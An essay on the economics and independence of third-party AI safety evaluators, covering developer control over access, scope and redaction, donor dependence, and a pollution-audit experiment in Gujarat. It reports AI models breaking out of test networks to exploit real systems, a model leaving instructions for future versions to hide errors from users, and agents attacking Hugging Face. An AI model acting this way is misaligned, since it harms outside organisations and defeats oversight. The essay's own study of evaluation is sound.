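Irregular is a company that tests how well models can break into computer systems. In a typical exercise, a model has to attack a fictional target on a network with no connection to the internet. In the summer of 2026, three developers disclosed that their models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests and exploited real systems.

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, reports that the models mostly used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, and treated the real systems as part of the exercise. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed a case in which the fictional target had the same name as a real website, which its model then attacked. The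 next day, Meta confirmed a breach of an outside company's service. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model 'hacked' another company's systems during testing* cites a report that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had altered that company's internal environment. Irregular said the cause was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed.

These accidents were visible because they harmed somebody outside the test. If a shared evaluator overlooked the same dangerous capability in every developer's model, nobody might notice. Suppose each evaluator has a 1 in 20 chance of a blind spot for a certain capability. If four developers use four evaluators whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all four tests miss it is about 1 in 160,000, compared with 1 in 20 if they all use the same evaluator. The average number of models that get a faulty test is the same in both cases, but a disagreement between separate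 evaluators can reveal the mistake.

A shared supplier also has advantages. Scores from the same test are easier to compare, and a correction made for one customer can help the others. Meta learned of its own incident from Irregular, which is preparing a paper on how to contain models during such tests.

### Why good tests are undersupplied

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model the economics of tests that must keep up with improving models. A model's score s is

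s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias (for instance, from training on the test questions), ε is random noise and B is the test's validity. If B halves, the variance of the noise quadruples.

Validity comes from the individual questions. In the model, a question's power to tell good models from bad ones is φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where θ is its difficulty and c is the capability of the best models. φ is highest when θ equals c, since a question that all models get right, or all get wrong, doesn't distinguish between them. The exposure z rises from 0 to 1 as developers or their models become able to predict the question. Easy questions lose their value as models improve, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a replacement rises ever faster with its difficulty. EquiStamp's unpublished software flaws fit that assumption.

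The public benefits from a valid test, but its producer can't charge everyone who benefits. Let V(B) be the social value of validity and C(I) the cost of investing I in it. Society would do best with the investment that maximises V(B) − C(I). The producer captures only a fraction α of the value and therefore maximises αV(B) − C(I). Their best choices satisfy

society: V′(B) × dB/dI = C′(I)

producer: α × V′(B) × dB/dI = C′(I)

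When α is below one, the producer invests too little. For example, suppose validity equals investment, with V = 100B − B²/2 and C = I²/2. Society's condition is then 100 − I = I, which gives an investment of 50. The producer's condition is α(100 − I) = I, so it invests 100α/(1 + α).

| Share of value captured (α, invented numbers) | Investment | Social value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 2,500 |
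| 50% | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 25% | 20 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 826 |

Buyer power can reduce α further, since a developer that negotiates a lower fee leaves the producer with less of the value. In the model, a more valid test always earns its producer more, which may still be too optimistic for safety tests. If a developer in a hurry to launch prefers a less thorough test, α could be zero or negative, and only donors, concern for reputation or the evaluator's conscience would support investment in quality.

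To show that the necessary experts are scarce, Esposito and Zhang use data on more than a thousand credentialed professionals from micro1, a company that supplies expert labour for AI work. Work that requires judgement and is hard to reduce to rules pays more on its platform. Micro1 benefits if its customers believe that these experts are scarce, though its data could still be accurate. But a surgeon's rate also reflects what surgeons earn in hospitals, and the higher pay doesn't measure how much a better-paid expert improves a test. The underinvestment result holds without these data.

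### Firms that sell training data and tests

A supplier can earn more from a test if it also sells the means to fix the faults it finds. Mercor and Scale AI sell training data as well as evaluations. A test that exposes a model's weakness in tax law can lead to an order for thousands of examples of tax work. Such a firm therefore has a commercial reason to invest in tests that find real faults, but also a reason to exaggerate them. A developer can protect itself by training on a small sample of the new data and measuring the improvement with someone else's test.

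Published scores create the opposite temptation, which is to go easy on a customer. If a developer spends $50 million a year on a supplier's data and $1 million on its evaluations, a harsh public score puts $51 million of the supplier's annual revenue at risk. Scale also publishes rankings of models on tests whose questions it keeps private. Meta owns nearly half of Scale and competes with the other developers in those rankings.

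Training data can spoil a test even if the supplier never leaks a question. Suppose the same lawyers write training tasks for one developer and questions for a public benchmark. They will probably choose similar cases and reward similar answers, which raises z for that developer's model. At a z of 0.6, a question keeps 40 per cent of its power to distinguish models. Competitors that bought their data elsewhere will look weaker than they are. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping live questions secret but publishing the procedures for writing and protecting them. A firm that sells both training tasks and test questions would need to state in those procedures who writes each and whether the two groups share material.

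### Dependence on a few donors

A donor that cares about the public can correct the underinvestment. In the example with α at 25 per cent, a donor that paid three quarters of the cost would bring investment back to 50, because the producer would then bear a quarter of the cost and receive a quarter of the value. But the donor would have to recognise which spending improves the test, and it may judge quality no better than other outsiders.

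By far the largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack article, attributes 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding for AI safety research to Coefficient Giving. This estimate may be unreliable, because the article gives $336 million as the organisation's spending on AI safety since 2017 and later as its spending on all causes since 2011. The estimate also covers the whole field, so an individual evaluator may get a much larger share of its budget from Coefficient Giving, or none.

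The same article reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood used savings to cover the $2.9 million it spent in 2024. The fall may only reflect a gap between grants. A commercial supplier with such accounts would probably have closed, and an evaluator without savings would have had to lay off its staff. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" and proposes that developers pay into a common fund.

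A dominant donor has some of a monopsonist's power. It can decide which subjects evaluators study and how much they can pay, and a group it turns down may have no other source of funding. The founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety platform that Coefficient Giving declined to fund, described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." But a foundation has no product launch that an unfavourable result could delay, so it has much less reason than a developer to want a favourable one.

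That difference is smaller when the donor owns part of a developer. Protos reported, without checking it, a claim that money from Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic compromises METR. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. METR's incomplete list of supporters does not name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. It does include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021.

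Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, though Anthropic still ranks first. The lower score is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company in which its funder holds shares, but nobody can know what SaferAI would have written with other funders.

An evaluator can reduce any one donor's power over it by finding more donors, as METR has done, but it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because developers provide this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

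## What an evaluated company controls: selection, access, scope and publication

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so a developer can't punish it by cutting a fee, but the developer can still deny it access. An unpaid evaluator bargains only over terms, such as how many days it gets and what it may publish.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor-funded team can spend four months either inside a developer or studying released models. It thinks the work on released models would be worth 40 to the public. The work inside would be worth 100 if the developer agreed to everything the team asked for, but the developer offers fewer models, supervised interviews and a report from which it can remove evidence, which reduces the value to 45. The team still does better to accept, because 45 is more than 40. It could get better terms if it had a better alternative. If another developer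 offered the team a project worth 60, for example, the first would have to match it or go without the assessment. A larger grant wouldn't help, since donors' money can't buy access that only the developer can give.

The developer also loses out if there is no outside evaluation, because it can't give an independent opinion of itself. A report written under very restrictive terms will reassure few people. A well-known evaluator can therefore refuse the worst terms, but it is unlikely to get everything it wants.

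### OpenAI's four assessors and Altman's pledge

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised the evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says this kind of access would let evaluators watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees.

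OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower than that.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would safeguards notice? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How well do OpenAI's own alignment evaluations work? | What is going wrong inside models during training? |
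| Duration | Four months, six staff | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Access | Selected models, code, training data and approved employees | Saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Payment | — | METR accepts none for such work | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | — |
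| Redaction | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information | — |
| Disputes | — | — | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | — |

The American magazine Mother Jones found the description of Goodfire's work the vaguest of those given for the four assessors. It also noted that OpenAI had not defined the "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" under which METR will work. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but one of the assessors, Transluce, agrees with the magazine's main criticism and states that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

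Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging app where employees discuss their work. She thought only two of the four could really talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, Boise State Public Radio reports.

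OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September. The Accord calls for independent external auditors or evaluators, a looser promise than employee-like access. Mowshowitz considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and notes that OpenAI started them voluntarily. But he reads the company's silence about Altman's pledge as a sign of retreat. OpenAI had not kept the pledge by late November, though it had not ruled out doing so. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they have not settled the details.

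### Choosing the evaluator and the question

A developer that wants outsiders to believe a report has a reason to choose a respected evaluator, which limits its search for a lenient one. It can be more selective about the evaluator's staff. Each Transluce employee needs OpenAI's approval before the pilot starts, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for refusing someone, but OpenAI could also use them as a pretext to reject a researcher who had criticised it, without outsiders knowing.

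OpenAI has serious reasons for caution. Evaluators may see code and training methods that competitors would pay a great deal for, and the same evaluators work with several developers. METR, for example, has staff inside Anthropic while it prepares to examine OpenAI's largest training run. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, says companies worry about evaluators' staff taking proprietary information to rivals. In that pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. Someone accompanied both researchers on site, and the devices OpenAI issued to them never left the premises.

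Such precautions protect secrets without necessarily limiting what an assessor can investigate. The choice of what to test affects the findings more directly. OpenAI describes its ordinary outside tests as open-ended work in which teams apply their own methods to a particular capability. For GPT-5, the areas included scheming and offensive cybersecurity. Evaluators can design demanding tests within the chosen areas, but risks outside them may go untested.

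Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI has already published evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A test of the finished model could miss how such behaviour started, so access to training records is valuable. But Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, certain models and certain periods. If Apollo suspected a similar problem in a model outside the agreement, it would need OpenAI's permission to investigate.

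METR's case allows a rare comparison of what an evaluator asked for and what it got. In October, METR published a proposal for assessing whether AI agents might act against their developer's intentions. It wrote that independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its November announcement that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. Within that scope, METR will set its own priorities and decide which analyses and experiments to run. The gap doesn't measure OpenAI's bargaining power precisely, because METR may have proposed an ideal it never expected any developer to accept. But METR's acceptance of the narrower scope shows that, like the team in the earlier example, it preferred a limited assessment to none.

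### Which model, and for how long

A developer has many versions of a model, and the public sees only some of them. The developer saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, throughout training, and may use a finished model internally for months before releasing it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI reported that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. Early checkpoints give evaluators more time, but launch candidates are closer to the product that people will use.

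When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it claimed a score of more than 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and found a score of about 10 per cent. OpenAI may have allowed its model more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems, so the comparison doesn't prove that the released model was worse. An evaluator's report should therefore identify the exact version tested and the test conditions.

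An evaluator with access only to public models can also underestimate how much a company's progress has sped up. METR spent about eleven weeks in 2026 studying how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published an estimate that progress had sped up 1.7 times, while METR estimated 1.9. METR explained that its estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

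Transluce will be able to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and to read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. But it can't publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders have no other way to check. OpenAI has a commercial reason for this rule, since such results could reveal its next product to competitors. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, so someone above the managers who run the models will learn of any problem Transluce finds, but customers and governments will have to rely on that committee to act.

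Some other developers have given evaluators broader access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer. The developers then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

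A short deadline can restrict an assessment as much as lack of access to a model. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI at first allowed two days and later invited them back twice. The three investigators had 18 working days between them, compared with about 500 for Apollo's six researchers over four months. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. They concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents from training and the attacking agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

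An evaluator with little time will look first for the problem it expects. It can check a known incident quickly if the records are in order, but a failure that nobody has noticed usually takes longer to find. Six days may have been enough to establish much of what happened at Hugging Face, but too few to learn much about whether OpenAI's agents had done similar things elsewhere.

### Whom an assessor may talk to

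Employees can tell an assessor which records to read and which official explanations their colleagues doubt. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo's researchers may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If an employee OpenAI has not selected contacts an assessor, the assessor must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report something awkward would therefore have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge.

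Suppose 5 of the 100 people working on a model know about a serious problem. If Apollo could interview 20 people chosen at random, it would have a 68 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the five. If it could choose only 10 at random, the chance would be 42 per cent. If OpenAI chose all 20, the chance might be zero, even if OpenAI picked them for innocent reasons, such as seniority or skill at explaining things. The right to suggest candidates is useful, but how useful depends on how often OpenAI agrees.

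Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule has some merit, because a single employee can be mistaken. But interviews are most useful for learning what is hardest to confirm from documents, such as pressure to approve a launch.

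Such conversations looked riskier after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

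Balesni's account is similar. He said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing. The researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

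OpenAI's research leaders responded that an investigation had found clear violations of the company's policies on sensitive information. They wrote that the breach went beyond what the letter described, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied that raising concerns had played any part in the firings and noted that many of OpenAI's researchers work with outside safety organisations. They gave no specifics, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

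Both accounts concern information that the researchers shared or handled, but they differ on whether sharing it was part of the job. Outsiders cannot judge which account is right without knowing what the three disclosed and to whom. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull away from METR, but it did not do so, and METR was among the four assessors in November. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who don't know what went wrong may well avoid assessors. Clear written rules about what employees can share would reduce this problem without revealing secrets.

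### Who owns the test

FrontierMath became controversial in January 2025 over its ownership. Epoch AI had presented the benchmark in November 2024 as several hundred original, unpublished problems, which models could not have seen in training. OpenAI had commissioned and paid for 300 of them, but the contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing this until December, when OpenAI announced o3's score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying, and Epoch AI later apologised for not being more open.

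OpenAI owned the 300 problems and could see nearly all of the solutions. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them. Epoch AI also prepared a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the answers. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But a developer that can read the problems, even without training on them, knows which areas of mathematics to work on and can choose the version of its model that scores best. Other developers had no such access, so even if everyone was honest, comparing their scores with OpenAI's may have been unfair.

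OpenAI's ownership of the test and the confidentiality of its funding caused different problems. If Epoch AI had disclosed the funding from the start, readers could have discounted OpenAI's score and the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part, but OpenAI could still have studied the test. The set with withheld answers reduced that advantage, but would not have revealed who was paying.

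The same issue can arise when an evaluator brings its own test into a developer's offices. During the pilot, Transluce may run some of its own tools and evaluations on computers and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. Unless the two agree otherwise, OpenAI might be able to keep the questions and the model's answers. An evaluator that wants to reuse a test would then have to replace the exposed questions, at its own expense if it takes no payment.

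### What the public gets to read

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives it before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. The second category could be very large, because almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report which additional access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, so readers will know where the assessment has a gap if OpenAI refuses an important request.

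Apollo's terms go further by not letting OpenAI request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, though it can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI can also withhold data from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. Mother Jones writes of OpenAI having the "final say" on much of the investigation, which fairly describes its control over scope and staff contact, but Apollo's publication terms don't give OpenAI a general veto over unfavourable findings.

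The protection is limited because it restricts OpenAI's reasons for requesting a removal, but not the removal's effect on the report. Suppose Apollo finds that a training method rewarded deception, and its main evidence is a description of that method. OpenAI can legitimately ask for the description to be removed, which would leave a serious accusation without its main evidence. OpenAI might make the same request only to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders can't tell which motive led to the request, and even Apollo may struggle to.

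METR and Redwood accepted more restrictive terms for their July pilot at OpenAI. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose these redactions. The report on Hugging Face was more open. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

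When redactions are common, readers learn little from seeing one unless the evaluator can also say whether the removed material mattered. Suppose that 20 of 100 assessments find a serious problem and the developer removes half of these findings as confidential. If the reports don't mark redactions, 90 of them look clean, and 10 of those hide a serious problem. If every report must mark its redactions, and 40 of the 80 harmless reports also have some for ordinary commercial reasons, readers can trust the 40 clean reports without marks. But 10 of the other 50 that look clean hide a serious problem. That is one in five, the same risk readers would have assumed before seeing any report.

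### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic has moved closer to employee-like access than OpenAI. On 18 September 2026, six days after Altman's pledge, it announced its arrangement with Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture both expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for embedded evaluation. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and had started talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

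Anthropic argues that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's arrangement fits this standard poorly because Anthropic pays for the work. METR is more financially independent, but it needs Anthropic's permission to do embedded work. Anthropic can also require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

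METR's separate study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, published on 5 November, shows how much a developer can remove even after giving generous access. METR received data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included METR's analysis of what might slow progress down.

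Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger that METR was worried about. The concern about helping other developers is plausible, but it would apply to much of the best evidence about dangerous progress at any developer. METR could at least tell readers that the evidence was missing, and it acknowledged that they had to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

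The study began before Anthropic's pledge and is not part of the embedded programme, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic will allow fuller reporting from that programme. METR's six staff may see much more than the earlier team did, but how much the public sees depends on decisions Anthropic has kept for itself.

### When an alarming finding helps the developer

A developer may sometimes prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one, because investors may take a finding that its model is dangerously capable mainly as evidence that the model is very good. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic was planning what could be the largest initial public offering ever for later in the same month that METR's study appeared. A finding that Anthropic's research had doubled in speed came at a very good time for attracting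 buyers. It also supported chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that the whole industry should slow down. Limits on all developers might hurt Anthropic less than limits it adopted alone.

If developers benefit from such findings, an alarming report doesn't by itself show that the evaluator is independent. But METR did not act like an evaluator trying to help sell shares, because it questioned the most dramatic numbers it was offered. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR called this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally faster. METR also pointed out that its main index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement.

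The commercial benefits are not guaranteed either. The study prompted calls for new regulation of AI systems that help to build their successors, and such regulation could cost Anthropic more than the publicity was worth. McCandlish described the work as a response to an important safety question, which may be entirely true even if the result also pleased investors.

The argument is weakest for findings about a developer's own conduct. A report that a model can do a skilled engineer's work may attract customers, but a report that the company lost control of its agents gives customers a reason to leave and opponents material for a lawsuit. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A developer that wanted only the alarming findings that make its models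 look capable could let evaluators measure the models' abilities while keeping them away from its safeguards and internal decisions. OpenAI's current programme doesn't follow that pattern, since Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own safeguards and tests may have missed.

### The next invitation

Evaluators often work with the same developer more than once. METR's *Featured Research* lists four pieces of work with Anthropic between October 2025 and May 2026, including reviews of three of Anthropic's risk reports. With repeat work, the evaluator learns where to look and can check whether the developer fixed earlier problems, but the developer decides whether to work with the evaluator again.

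Suppose a follow-up assessment would be worth 200 to an evaluator's mission, and the chance of being invited to do it is 90 per cent after a mild report and 60 per cent after a harsh one. The harsh report then lowers the expected value of future work by 60. If publishing the harsh finding now is worth 50 to the public, even an evaluator that cares only about the public might soften it, without any payment or threat from the developer.

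Transluce will be in roughly this position when it writes up its six-week pilot, because OpenAI has not yet settled the terms of the larger assessment planned for 2027. OpenAI's treatment of METR suggests that a harsh report does not always end a relationship. METR helped reveal the scale of the Hugging Face attack in August, and OpenAI chose it again in November. Dropping METR would have looked like retaliation, particularly after the dismissals. A less famous evaluator can't count on the same protection, because few people would notice if it were dropped.

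### Minimum conditions and Audit Cards

An evaluator can make a developer's control less harmful by disclosing it to readers. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the existing evaluation reports it examined left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the kind of access they had to the model. The paper proposes that each evaluation include a standard summary of who the evaluators were, what they examined, their methods, their access and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result.

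A summary like this would let readers distinguish a report by, say, six people who spent four months with internal models from one by two people who had four days with a public version, even if both found no evidence of dangerous behaviour. It can't show that the evaluators did their work well, and they can complete it only if they are allowed to disclose the terms. The contract that kept Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding would also have kept it from filling in the most important line of such a summary.

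AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations. It sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, its access and the transparency of its work. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. A shared standard means that evaluators don't each have to write their own list of demands, and it makes different developers' terms easier to compare.

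How much AEF-1 strengthens evaluators depends on whether they refuse offers that fall below it. In the example at the start of this section, the team accepted terms worth 45 because its alternative was worth 40. If every credible evaluator refused anything below 70, the developer would have to improve its offer or admit nobody, much as a price floor constrains a single buyer. If it admitted nobody, the public would lose an assessment worth 45. If evaluators use the standard only to describe their conditions, the developer can still offer 45, but it will have to do so publicly.

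## Whether inspectors paid by the inspected report accurately

An evaluator that softens a harsh finding may keep its fee or its access. But if it calls a dangerous model safe and somebody later discovers the mistake, other clients, donors and governments may stop trusting it. Several older industries in which companies can also choose and pay their own inspectors provide evidence on how inspectors weigh these incentives.

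### When a truthful report pays

Suppose an inspector has found a serious problem and cares only about money. Reporting the problem pays better than hiding it when

s × R > k × (1 − r) × F/(1 − δ)

Here s is the chance that somebody catches a false pass, and R is what the inspector then loses, such as fines and lost clients. A truthful report raises the chance of losing this client by k, r is the share of the lost business that the inspector can replace, and F is the yearly profit from the client. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar received next year. If δ is 0.9, a profit of $1 million every year, starting now, is worth $10 million.

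Suppose, using invented numbers, that F is $1 million, δ is 0.9, k is 0.4 and s is 0.1. If the inspector can't replace any of the lost business, a truthful report costs it $4 million on average, so R must exceed $40 million to keep it honest. If it can replace 80 per cent of it, R only has to exceed $8 million.

| Loss R needed to make a truthful report pay (invented numbers) | No business replaced (r = 0) | Half replaced (r = 0.5) | Most replaced (r = 0.8) |
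|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of being caught | $200 million | $100 million | $40 million |
| 10% chance | $40 million | $20 million | $8 million |
| 50% chance | $8 million | $4 million | $1.6 million |

Having few buyers weakens an evaluator's independence because lost clients are harder to replace. An accountant in a large city can replace a lost client within a few months, while an evaluator with four possible customers may never replace one.

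It also limits R, because an inspector can't lose more business than it has. If each client is worth $10 million, an inspector with three clients loses at most $30 million when a false report comes to light. That is less than the $40 million needed when r is zero. With five clients, R could reach $50 million. A fine or a lawsuit could raise R further, but only up to what the inspector can pay.

The condition leaves out honesty and commitment to a mission, which may matter a great deal at a non-profit. For an evaluator that charges no fee, F is the value of future access to the developer.

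### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, many polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollution in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The rules are strict on paper. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years and may audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its licence for filing false reports.

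Auditors and factory managers said that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, concluded that auditors often skipped some measurements and made up the readings.

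With the regulator's help, the researchers tested a different system for two years at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

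Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors seem to have favoured figures just below the limit, which looked less suspicious than very low ones.

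| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

The new rules therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false passes, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

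A survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers capped extreme readings from a few plants, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the readings were genuine.

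The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution. The regulator used its most severe measures, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly in the worst cases. It used these measures or threatened closure in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even when its auditor reported accurately.

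### Why the experiment can't show which reform worked

Every plant under the new rules was subject to all the reforms, so comparing the two groups measures only their combined effect. Measuring each reform separately would have required several groups with different combinations of reforms, and 473 plants were too few for that.

In the condition for truthful reporting, random assignment brings k close to zero because a plant can't dismiss an auditor it didn't choose. Back-checks raise s. The higher fee may raise R, since an auditor expelled from the scheme would lose better-paid work. One of these changes might have been enough on its own, or each might have failed without the others.

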